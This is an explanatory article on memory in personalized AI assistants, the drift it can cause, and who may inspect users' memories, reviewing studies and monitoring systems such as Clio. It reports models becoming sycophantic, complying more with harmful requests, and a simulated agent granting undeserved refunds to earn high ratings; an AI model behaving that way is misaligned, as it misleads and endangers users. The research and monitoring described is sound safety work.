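# User privacy and the inspection of personalized AI memories and histories

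## What a personalized AI remembers, and who can see it

A personalized AI assistant is a chatbot that keeps information about each user between conversations and uses it to answer them. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all work this way now. Two people can ask the same product the same question and get different answers, because the software gives the model different notes about each of them. Users usually want this, but the notes could also make an assistant behave in ways its developer didn't intend, such as agreeing with whatever its user already believes. Checking for that may mean reading what the user told the assistant in confidence, and people disagree about who should be allowed to do so and what they should be allowed to read.

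### One set of weights, many instances

A language model's weights are the billions of numbers set by training, and in ordinary use they are the same for everybody. The context varies. It consists of all the text the model receives before it answers: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and the user's latest message. Unless something else is added to the context, the model has no other information about the user. For it to "remember" in June a remark the user made in March, other software has to save the remark and put it back into the context.

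*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) sorts memory designs by whether the memory is stored inside the model, in its weights and running state, or outside it, in text records and searchable indexes. The big consumer assistants rely on the outside kind, which is why users can move their memories without moving the model's weights. Google's *Make the switch* describes how a user can paste a ready-made prompt into a rival assistant, get back a summary of their preferences, and paste that summary into Gemini.

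An *instance* is one model together with the memory and history it holds for one user, so millions of instances can share the same weights. Its *memory state* is everything the software keeps about the user between conversations and feeds back to the model, including saved notes, synthesized summaries, retrieved past chats, and local files. The *history* is the stored record of the conversations. The *provider* is the company that runs the assistant and usually stores its memories.

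### ChatGPT's three memory systems

ChatGPT's first memory feature, "saved memories", launched in April 2024. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement of its current memory system, describes these memories as short notes that the model wrote during a conversation, mostly in response to a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The software kept the notes in a list and carried them into later chats.

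ChatGPT wrote most of its memory notes without being asked, according to a study of 80 people's records. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the records of people who had requested their ChatGPT data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and then donated it to research. Each new note appears in those records as a call from the model to a tool named "bio". Only 4% of the 2,050 notes followed a message containing an explicit request word such as "remember" or "store". The true share of unprompted notes is probably slightly below 96%, because a keyword search misses requests in unusual wording.

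The notes were personal, too. Dash and colleagues counted GDPR-defined personal data in 28% of them, and in 52% something about the user's state of mind, most often a wish or a goal. One example entry records a fear of failure over career decisions. About a third of the participants had health information in their notes, although OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive details unless the user asked. (An AI model did the labelling. It matched the human annotators 93% of the time on states of mind but only 74% on personal data, so the 28% is the rougher figure.)

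Most notes were faithful to the conversation. The researchers had a model grade each note against the user's full history. By this measure, 77% restated or paraphrased something the user had written, 14% were reasonable inferences, and 9% had weak or no support. For example, a person who typed "Give me bands like Nirvana" was recorded as liking Nirvana. In a similar but harmless case, the reporter behind Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) once asked for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils, and ChatGPT has treated that one-off request as a lasting dislike of lentils ever since.

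In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that synthesizes a memory state from past chats. Users no longer had to say anything that sounded like a request to remember something. At first dreaming only supplemented the list of saved memories, but in June 2026 OpenAI made a much stronger version the foundation of ChatGPT's memory. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile, under headings such as work, hobbies and travel, which the software rewrites as things change. For example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes, in August, a note that the user went.

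OpenAI tests its memory systems in three areas. Recall of facts about the user rose from 41.5% with the 2024 system to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026, The Decoder reports. The score for following preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, and the score for keeping up with the passage of time rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%. These tests measure whether the model uses memory when it should, but not whether memory also changes answers it should leave alone, which is the effect relevant to drift.

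Users of the new system can review a summary of what the software has synthesized. They can correct it, add to it, or mark a topic as one ChatGPT should not bring up again. But the summary differs from the memory state. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes the summary as a high-level view that may leave out less relevant details, details that are "unsuitable for the summary", and details from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. A list of sources can also appear under an answer, such as the past chat or email that shaped it, but OpenAI warns that this list may be incomplete too.

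Amanda Caswell writes in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* that a user can spot a wrong fact they stated themselves and delete it in seconds, but a wrong assumption the software inferred is harder to see and can affect every later answer. This matters for any scheme that relies on users to check memories, because with the current ChatGPT, even the user cannot read their own instance's whole memory state.

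When ChatGPT saves a note from a chat, a user who wants to erase the information has to delete both the note and the chat, because deleting one leaves the other in place. OpenAI may keep a log of deleted notes for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging.

### Claude and Gemini

Anthropic has moved in roughly the opposite direction. Claude's older memory, which some business customers still have, was a summary that the software rewrote every 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, the current version saves short topic files during the conversation, and users can open, edit or delete every file. Claude leaves out health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user opts in, and it never stores some things, such as immigration status. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains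 that, besides using these files, Claude can search a paying user's past chats and pull passages from them into the context. Those searches appear in the conversation as they happen.

Gemini keeps a list of things the user has asked it to remember, and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains how to view and edit it. Gemini also uses past chats to generate less visible "personalized insights", including sensitive information, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. To keep a chat from being used for personalization, the user has to delete it. When Gemini draws on connected services such as Gmail or Photos, Google promises only to try to indicate what it used.

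### What counts as drift

*Drift* is a lasting change in an instance's behaviour away from what its developer intended, caused by its accumulated memory state. Because drift is defined by behaviour, a set of innocent notes could cause it, and a strange-looking note is not drift if it never alters an answer.

To measure it, one can put a fixed set of test questions to the model twice, once with the user's memory state and once with an empty one, and then do the same again at a later date. Write $S(m,t)$ for the score of the model with memory state $m$ at date $t$, for example the share of false claims that it corrects. The effect of memory at that date is the gap

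$$G(t) = S(m_t, t) - S(\varnothing, t)$$

and the change in the effect between the two dates is $G(t_2) - G(t_1)$.

An example with invented numbers shows why the tester needs the empty-memory run both times. Suppose that with no memory the model corrects 90 of 100 false claims in March and 92 in September, after the provider has updated the weights. With one user's memory state, it corrects 88 in March and 61 in September, so the gap goes from −2 to −31. A general decline in the model cannot explain the loss, because the model improved slightly when it had no memory. The new weights could still be reacting more strongly to the same old notes. To rule that out, the tester would have to run the March memory state on the September model, which is possible only if someone saved a copy before the self-rewriting profile changed.

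Comparing a model's answers with and without memory cannot by itself separate drift from wanted adaptation. If a vegetarian asks for dinner ideas, the model might suggest lentil soup with memory and roast chicken without it, a large difference that the user welcomes. The difference may be just as large for a user who has spent months insisting on a false belief about vaccines and whose assistant has stopped correcting it. Repeating the comparison on a second date shows whether the effect has grown or lasted, but the difference would also grow for someone who became a vegetarian between the two dates.

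Telling the two cases apart requires a standard from outside the comparison, which is a statement of which answers the developer wants to depend on the user. A dinner suggestion should depend on the user, but an answer about whether a vaccine causes a disease should not. For other questions, the developer may not have decided. One of the notes in Dash and colleagues' data describes a user who relies heavily on ChatGPT's advice because money is short and doctors are hard to reach. The developer might want the assistant to give this person fuller medical answers than it gives others, or to press harder for a visit to a clinic. Memory would cause either change, but someone would have to write down what the developer intends before anyone could tell whether the change counts as drift.

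Users, at least, can fairly easily compare a model's answers with and without personalization. ChatGPT's temporary chats can run either way and save nothing to memory, so the test doesn't alter the memory being tested. Google is introducing a switch that turns personalization off for a single Gemini chat. Because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, the user needs to ask each question several times.

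Testing a personalized AI for drift by reading only its answers has two less obvious difficulties. ChatGPT fetches personal context only when it seems likely to improve the answer, so a generic test question may not trigger retrieval, leaving drift undetected. Good test questions have to resemble what the user talks about, so whoever chooses them needs to know something about the user. The answers can also reveal what is in the memory. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a user asks what to buy for an underwater photography setup, and the personalized reply begins by naming their camera, its housing and both of their flash units. Those details are harmless, but a tester who never opens the memory could learn sensitive ones the same way.

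### Who can see what today

*Inspection* is any check of an instance's memory state, history or behaviour by someone other than its user. Several parties could already inspect an instance, but independent auditors, who are most often proposed for the job, have the least access. In November 2026 OpenAI began placing staff from four outside organisations on its premises to evaluate model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The research group Transluce, one of the four, describes its six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive.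 The pilot's stated purposes do not include reading an individual user's memory. Researchers who want to do that depend on data donation, in which users hand over their own exported records, as the 80 people in the ChatGPT study did.

| Who | What they can see | Conditions and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Their own chats, plus a list of notes (Claude, older ChatGPT) or a summary (current ChatGPT) | ChatGPT's summary leaves details out |
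| The provider's software | Chats, memory state, and any files or email the user has connected | At OpenAI, limited safety uses continue with memory switched off; Google holds chats for 72 hours even when the user has turned saving off |
| The provider's staff and contractors | At OpenAI, user content, for four listed purposes; at Google, a subset of chats | OpenAI logs each access; Google detaches chats from the account before contractors see them, and keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals |
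| An outside auditor | Evaluations, safeguards and monitoring systems, within an agreed scope; records that users donate | No announced route into the memory of a user who has not volunteered |
| A court | Whatever the provider still holds and the law lets the court demand | Deletion helps only if the provider has no legal or security reason to keep a copy |

OpenAI lets people read user content for four purposes: investigating abuse or a security incident, giving support and troubleshooting the product, handling legal matters, and improving model performance. Checking for drift is not listed, and would fit best under improving model performance. But users can opt out of that, and there is no reason to think that the instances most in need of a check belong to users who haven't opted out.

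Employers may also have access when people use an assistant through work. Anthropic states on a help page that the owners of a business account cannot view or edit an employee's individual memories. But it states on the same page that administrators can export memory entries, conversation history and incognito chats, so an employee who read only the first statement would be misled.

The provider's software has to read the memory state to answer the user, and perhaps only the builders of encrypted assistants dispute this, since they try to hide even that reading from the provider. People disagree about what else may be done with the memory state, and there are four main positions. Some want trained reviewers to open individual memory states under strict rules, because drift arises from one person's notes and experiments suggest that such notes can change how a model behaves. Supporters of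 aggregate monitoring want software to analyse many conversations together and release only group-level descriptions and counts. A third group, stricter about privacy, wants histories that only the user can read, and accepts that the provider then loses its own means of checking. A fourth group wants automated checks on every instance that release only a warning when a check fails.

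## The case for inspecting individual memories

Developers normally test a model before release, when it has no users and therefore no memories. Such a test measures $S(\varnothing, t)$, the score with an empty memory. This score is the same for every instance running on the same weights, so the test cannot distinguish an assistant that still corrects its user's mistakes from one that has stopped. If drift comes from combining a model with one person's memory, finding it requires examining that combination, which exists only in real instances.

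This argument rests on two factual claims. The first is that memory changes behaviour the developer cares about. The second is that the change depends on what the particular memory contains. If it didn't, the developer could measure the change once on a made-up user and correct for it everywhere. Recent experiments support the first claim well, but the evidence for the second is more mixed.

### Agreement with the user

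The most realistic experiment used two weeks of real conversations. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its user or agree too readily. In the experiment, 38 students from 11 US colleges used the researchers' own chatbot for whatever they would normally ask an AI, making an average of 90 queries each.

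The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten cases, forum users had decided that the poster had. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it never suggested that the user had done something wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a participant's conversations, and with a short memory profile that software had generated from those conversations.

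| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with the user's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

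So memory can matter a great deal, but it's less clear that its content was responsible. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction had more influence than the information about the user. When they filled the context with unrelated conversations that contained nothing about anybody in the study, sycophancy still rose by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. A developer could find this kind of effect without any user's data.

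The content of the conversations mattered more in politics. Two of the models explained possible government policies on ten topics, and participants rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Having the conversations in context made no significant difference on average. But explanations were a quarter to half a point closer to the participant's views, on a four-point scale, when the model could infer that person's politics very accurately than when it could infer nothing.

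The conversations in this experiment were real, but Jain and colleagues built the memory profiles themselves. They could not test commercial memory features directly because providers don't expose them to outside developers. Another weakness is that a language model did the scoring. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

Invented memories can produce much higher failure rates. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 200 questions that called for an objective answer. Each question came with notes about a fictional user, some of which recorded a relevant belief or trait. The median model gave a sycophantic answer to 97.8% of the questions, and the best model, GPT-5.2, to 59%.

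Those figures do not estimate how often real users get sycophantic answers. The researchers built the test with a search algorithm that looked for combinations of notes and questions on which models fail. They also let each model answer each question three times and counted the question as failed if any answer was bad. That rule alone can raise a failure rate of 72% per answer to 97.8% per question, because a model that passes 28% of the time on every question passes three times in a row only about 2% of the time ($0.28^3 \approx 0.022$).

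PersistBench is more useful for its controls. Switching memory off substantially reduced sycophancy. In a separate set of 200 questions, the researchers tested whether notes about one part of a user's life leak into answers about another, such as school experiences into medical advice. Shuffling the memories among the fictional users cut the failure rate by a factor of 2 to 12. This supports the second claim, that the particular combination matters, but less strongly than it seems to, because the researchers had picked the original combinations for causing failures. Almost any shuffle would have lowered the rate.

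### Refusals of harmful requests

Memory can also weaken a model's refusals, even when the notes are harmless. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents PS-Bench, a benchmark that combines harmful requests with the life histories of ten fictional people, who talk about topics such as hobbies, work and plans. The researchers ran five models with five memory systems. DeepSeek-V3.2 complied with 9% of the harmful requests without memory and 21% to 31% with it, depending on the system. GPT-4o went from 14.5% to between 25% and 29%, and GPT-4o-mini from 23% to between 27% and 30%. Across all the models, compliance rose by 15.8% to 243.7% relative to the rate without memory.

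Guo and colleagues argue that the model uses the notes to infer why the user is asking, and that its inferences are too charitable. In one example, a user who often goes hiking makes a dangerous request involving fire, and the model treats it as a question about campfires.

They tested the explanation by adding conversations on one theme, such as depression or shortage of money, to a fictional user's history. Compliance rose mainly for requests related to the theme and stayed about the same or fell for others. This is better evidence for the second claim than the shuffled memories, because the harmful requests stayed the same and only the histories changed. It also suggests that drift is hard to find by reading notes, because a reviewer who saw that a user likes hiking would have no reason to worry.

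An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in many steps using tools, can produce this kind of memory by itself. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, let a coding agent work through a standard set of software problems for three rounds and write down strategies that helped. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code before this, but only 54.4% with its own notes in the context. Its weights had not changed, and no person had told it anything in confidence.

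### Change over time

Two of the research groups followed their systems over repeated interactions, which can show whether the effect of memory grows.

Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its safety held steady until it collapsed at round 60. Using the logs, they traced the collapse to a refund the agent had granted between rounds 50 and 60. The customer had no good claim to the refund but had given the agent a high rating. From then on, the agent associated refunds with high ratings and granted refunds too freely.

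This result is probably the best argument for inspecting individual instances repeatedly. The agent would have passed a check at round 50, and its earlier test scores showed no sign of the coming collapse. The researchers also needed the logs to find the cause. But the study simulated only one scenario with one model, Qwen2.5-72B, and used only ten test requests, so each answer moves the score by ten points.

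In a related test, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 sets of past experiences by hand and gave them to seven models. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro copied whatever had earned good ratings before, even though this went against the interests of the user or the business. In one case, a medical assistant whose earlier patients had liked reassurance told a gunshot victim to try deep breathing. Without the memories, none of the models failed in this way.

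*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models over three rounds with deliberately misleading notes. Most of the notes were nearly accurate but left out a warning. One, for example, recorded that coffee had relieved someone's headache. After each round, the model's answer went into its memory. In one version, a simulated user also praised risky advice and complained about cautious advice. With this feedback, the average rate of unsafe answers rose from 72% in the first round to 85% and then 88%. Without it, the rate was 76%, 75% and 80%.

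At first sight the version with feedback shows drift. But Xie and colleagues also ran three of the models on the same advice questions without any memory, and two of those models did worse in the later rounds too. Qwen3-32B, for example, gave unsafe answers to 51% of the first-round questions and 67% of the third-round ones. It had no memory to accumulate, so the later questions must have been harder. Subtracting the no-memory rate gives the effect of the memory itself. For Gemini 2.5 Pro with feedback, this effect grew from 39 points in the first round to 59 in the third. For the two Qwen models it shrank, from 36 points to 28 and from 42 to 20. (Part of the shrinkage may come from a ceiling, since Qwen3-32B with memory was already failing on 94% of questions.)

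Memory made even less difference in a second set of 83 tasks, where the models had to use tools such as email. Qwen3-32B failed 89% of these tasks in the third round, with or without memory. An inspector who saw only the failures with memory could easily have blamed the model's notes.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a later report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, where Shao and several co-authors also work. It found that newer models still learn unsafe shortcuts from memory, and that reminding them about safety gives only superficial protection. But agents that took part in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not seem to become less safe, which suggests that an agent can take in a lot of new material without drifting.

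### Changed answers or changed values

These experiments show that a model gave different answers while certain text was in its context, but they do not show that its values changed. The weights stayed the same throughout, and the researchers could remove the effect by removing the text. Adding a single instruction also reduced the effect. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision, refusals of malicious requests recovered from 54.4% to 66.9%.

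Evidence of changed values would have to include similar shifts on subjects the notes don't cover. But Guo and colleagues' models became more compliant mainly on subjects close to those in the notes. The coding agent comes closest to showing such a shift, because notes about fixing software made it more willing to write malicious programs. But both are programming tasks, and a context full of advice on completing such tasks might make the model more inclined to complete the next one.

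Whether memory changes an assistant's values in general or only on certain subjects matters a lot for inspection. If the change is general, a tester could discover it with a few general questions, without knowing anything about the user. If it is limited to subjects in the notes, the tester has to know or guess those subjects.

### Three ways to inspect an instance

An inspector can read an instance's memory, read its conversations, or load its memory into a copy of the model and read only the copy's answers to fixed questions. An invented example shows how much each method reveals. Daniel, a retired electrician, has spent five months asking his assistant about investing in his brother-in-law's restaurant. In February, the assistant told him to look at the accounts before paying anything. In June, when he said he would remortgage his house to invest more, it praised his boldness.

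Suppose a reviewer reads the 40 notes in Daniel's memory and finds one that records his dislike of being lectured about risk. This note might be the cause, but the reviewer can't tell whether it has ever changed an answer. The reviewer has also learned that Daniel has diabetes, is separated from his wife, and has not told his children about the investment. If the real cause was a harmless-looking note about his confidence in his own judgement, the reviewer might miss it. If the assistant were ChatGPT, the reviewer would need the provider's internal copy, because the summary shown to users is incomplete.

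A reviewer who read the conversations would see the bad advice and roughly when it began, but couldn't tell whether memory was responsible. The provider might have updated the model in April, or the restaurant's accounts might really have improved. This method also exposes the most information, because the reviewer sees everything Daniel typed, including a long account of the debts of his brother-in-law, who never agreed to any provider's terms.

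In the third method, a tester copies Daniel's memory into a separate session without opening it. The tester then asks each of 20 fixed questions about money ten times with his memory and ten times with an empty one. Suppose the model advises caution in 190 of 200 answers without the memory and in 80 of 200 with it. That drop from 95% to 40% is strong evidence that the memory is affecting the advice. It doesn't show which note is responsible, but software could look for the note by removing one at a time and repeating the questions.

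The third method exposes much less, though an answer might still mention Daniel's insulin. And if the 20 questions had been about vaccines instead of money, his assistant might have passed.

Jain and colleagues used a version of this third method, giving each participant's record to several models and scoring the answers. They suggest that a model might detect its own drift without a human tester by comparing the answers it gives with and without context.

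The copied memory is the best of the three methods for measuring drift because only it compares the same model with and without the notes. Reading is more useful afterwards, for working out what went wrong. With the customer-service agent, for example, the test scores showed the collapse, but only the logs revealed the refund behind it.

### Who has asked for such inspections

Researchers who study memory have asked for tests that use real people's context, but their proposals are fairly modest. Jain and colleagues recommend field studies in which users judge a model's answers to test questions in their own chat windows, so nobody else has to open the memory. In MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain says it is easy in hindsight to say AI companies should run evaluations like this one, but that such evaluations take a lot of time and investment.

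Professional evaluators want much deeper access to AI companies, for a different reason. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside evaluators should have the same access as employees. It says that checking a finished model shortly before release misses dangers that arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concentrates on scheming, where a model secretly works against its developer. It isn't obvious that either aim requires reading what ordinary users tell their assistants.

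None of these researchers and evaluators defends routine human reading of ordinary users' memories. One can argue for that policy from their experiments, but it goes well beyond what they have asked for.

The outside assessors who gained access to AI companies in autumn 2026 don't appear to have access to users' memories either. Transluce has published the terms of its access at OpenAI. Its staff can use a handful of models, read their unedited reasoning, and see selected alignment evaluations, safety documents and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. Users' conversations and memories are not on the list. Transluce may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce has promised to publish what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

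Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them during training, evaluation and internal deployment (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Internal deployment means OpenAI's own use of its models, so any conversations the team reads there would presumably come from OpenAI's staff rather than its customers.

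It is less clear whether outside evaluators can read users' conversations at Anthropic. In October 2026 the company announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive promised such access in response to a pledge by Anthropic. But employee-like access may not include users' conversations, because a company can prevent most of its own employees from reading them.

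### Whether invented users could replace real ones

Critics of inspection can reply that a provider doesn't need real users' memories. It could simulate thousands of users for months, let the commercial memory system build memories of them, and test the resulting instances. This would be more realistic than the outside benchmarks, which have to imitate the memory system. Most of what researchers know about memory-induced failures already comes from invented data.

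The reply is largely right about finding weaknesses. If a model tends to flatter users who have told it their beliefs, testing with fictional users can reveal that before release, and a provider that hasn't tried this has little justification for opening real memories. Providers may also be able to fix some weaknesses for all users at once. When Xie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro correct misleading notes and check facts on the web, the share of its answers to the first-round advice questions that were unsafe fell from 67% to 19%.

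General fixes can make memory less useful, however. Pulipaka and colleagues tried passing on only notes that closely matched the user's question. The strictest filter they report cut the average sycophancy failure rate from 88% to 14%, but it also raised the rate at which models failed to make full use of helpful memories from 20% to 97%, which leaves little reason to have a memory. A provider that wants to keep personalization useful will probably have to accept some risk of drift.

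Fictional users are also a poor guide to how common drift is. PersistBench and MemEvoBench use cases designed to cause failures, so their failure rates can't be applied to the public. Estimating how common drift is would take a sample of real memories, which volunteers could provide. Volunteers may withhold the most revealing material, although in Jain and colleagues' study only 6 of the 38 participants deleted anything, and they removed 14 queries in total.

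The larger problem is that the sample is too small to reliably catch rare cases. Suppose one instance in 10,000 has drifted badly. A random sample of 80 people, the number who donated their ChatGPT records to Dash and colleagues, would have only about a 0.8% chance of including such an instance ($1 - 0.9999^{80}$). To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the researchers would need about 30,000 donors.

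A sample, real or simulated, also can't show which users outside it have an assistant that has gone wrong. A provider could learn from simulations that one generous refund can corrupt a customer-service agent, but not which of its customers' agents has just granted one. Finding the problem in Daniel's assistant requires a person or a program to examine that assistant, so this part of the case for individual inspection survives the objection.

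Even when there is good reason to examine memories, having a person read them is much easier to defend once a test or a complaint has pointed to a particular instance and someone needs to find the cause. If one instance in 10,000 drifts, reviewers who opened memories at random would read the private notes of about 10,000 people for each case they came across, and they might not recognise it, since harmless notes can cause drift.

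## The case for monitoring in aggregate

A provider that finds a fault in its memory software usually fixes it for everyone at once, by changing the software or retraining the model. To do that, it needs to know that its assistants have become too agreeable about, say, family investments, and roughly how often this happens, but not whose assistants they are. This is probably the best argument for monitoring assistants in aggregate, without anyone reading a chat.

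There are practical arguments too. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, point out that users send millions of messages a day, far more than any team could read, and that reading them would be repetitive and sometimes distressing. Software can also notice a pattern spread across hundreds of accounts, each of which looks ordinary on its own. (Whether it can pick out one drifting instance is a harder question, which a later section takes up.)

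### How Clio works

Tamkin and colleagues built a system called Clio at Anthropic, which now calls it Anthropic Insights. It starts from a sample of conversations. Suppose the sample includes the June conversation in which Daniel's assistant praised his plan to remortgage his house.

1. A Claude model reads the conversation and answers a fixed set of questions about it. Asked what task the user is working on, it might answer "deciding whether to invest in a relative's business". Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other identifying details.
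2. A second model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts sentences with similar meanings close together. The software then sorts the answers into groups, and Daniel's lands among other questions about money and family.
3. The software discards any group that contains too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary, again with instructions to leave out private information.
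5. A model rates each summary for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5. The software removes summaries that could identify a person, a small group or a particular organisation.
6. An analyst sees the titles, summaries and group sizes, along with tallies for simpler questions, such as whether the assistant pushed back on the user at any point.

Daniel's conversation would therefore add one to the size of a group and one to the number of conversations without pushback. In 2024 the whole process cost about $49 for 100,000 conversations, so it is cheap enough to run often.

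To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on known subjects, in 15 languages and 20 broad categories. Clio recovered the right category for 94% of them, compared with 5% for random guessing, and for 84% of a similar set on harmful subjects. Even this system required people to read some chats. Anthropic staff read 200 real conversations to check Clio's summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate.

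In a test of Clio's privacy protections on 5,000 real conversations, a model that graded text for privacy found private information in about 10% of the raw chats, about 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the group summaries. The grader was right 98% of the time on 1,237 test cases with known answers. But nobody had written the conversations to defeat Clio's protections, so the test did not measure how well they hold up against deliberate attempts.

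### What it has caught

Clio has found abuse that no single conversation would reveal. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was innocuous, but the accounts belonged to a network producing spam. Clio also found coordinated accounts using one elaborate template for sexually explicit role-play, and others reselling access to Claude.

However, these cases don't quite show that a provider can do without reading conversations. For safety work, Anthropic switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. In all three cases, the suspicious groups went to staff who are allowed to read flagged conversations, and Anthropic investigated the accounts before removing them.

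Clio's check on Anthropic's safety filters is a better example. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how worrying each conversation was, then compared each group's average rating with how often the filters had flagged its conversations. The filters wrongly flagged requests for résumé help and Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. An engineer can fix such errors without knowing who the users are. If drift has a common cause in the memory software, a provider might be able to fix it in the same way.

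### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

The closest thing to a study of drift across a whole user base is *Who's in Charge?* (2026), in which Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied what they call disempowerment. They used Clio to search 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025 for those that might give people false beliefs, or in which people handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-level scale, from none to severe.

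About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common, appearing in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but fewer than 1% of those about software development. When Claude risked distorting a user's view of reality, it was most often by agreeing too readily, the same failure that memory produced in the experiments on sycophancy.

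Sharma and colleagues also rated conversations on which users had given feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential seemed to rise, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released new Claude models around that time, but the researchers don't attribute the rise to the new models. Different people might have started giving feedback, or users might have come to trust AI more. Privacy restrictions limited the study to single conversations, so it couldn't follow users over time or show whether accumulated memory contributed to the rise.

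The severe rates are also less certain than they look. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it for all except those that people rated severe. Small errors also matter a lot when the behaviour is rare. If the process wrongly labelled 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%.

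Users gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to others, which supports monitoring regardless of the exact rates. A provider that waited for complaints would probably hear little about an assistant that had become too agreeable, because its user would be pleased with it.

### Letting outsiders ask the questions

Until 2026, only Anthropic's staff could use Clio, so the public had to rely on the questions Anthropic chose to ask. In August, Anthropic (2026) reported on a pilot with the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and the evaluator METR. Each team designed its own study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers received summaries and counts for groups of conversations but never saw an individual conversation.

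According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company could review the work for user privacy, confidential information, material that would help people misuse Claude, and accuracy, but had no other say over the findings. It altered or removed fewer than 4% of the groups in each study, mostly where a summary described how users had got around its safeguards. The samples left out customers on Team and Enterprise plans and developers who use Claude through its API, so the pilot can't show how Claude behaves for them.

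The Stanford lab found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, which affect other people or are hard to undo. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time. The Oxford lab came closest to studying drift, because it examined how Claude's behaviour relates to its users' feelings. Within conversations, Claude's warmth correlated with more positive users, and its refusals and disagreements correlated with users pushing back. These correlations don't show which side influenced the other.

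The most useful lesson for monitoring was that a badly phrased question can put conversations into misleading groups, and the mistake is hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations to check. Anthropic's researchers deal with this by revising their questions many times over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review, so they practised on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could compare the answers with the text. But people use WildChat more for casual and creative purposes, and some questions that had worked there gave misleading results for Claude's users. Anthropic withheld all the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected a problem with the wording.

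Questions about an assistant's faults are especially risky. If a question asks what the assistant did badly, Claude will find a fault in every conversation, even the good ones. The summaries can then exaggerate the fault, describing ordinary agreement with the user as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic recommends always allowing the answer "nothing notable" and using multiple-choice questions to measure how common something is.

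It also warns that nobody validated Clio's published accuracy for questions about how the model behaves. The published figures, including the 94%, are for questions about a conversation's topic. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use Clio to find drift, because drift is defined by behaviour. To help fill it, researchers could test their questions on Claude conversations donated by users who agreed to let them read the text. These would probably resemble Claude's traffic more closely than WildChat does.

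### An audit and an attack

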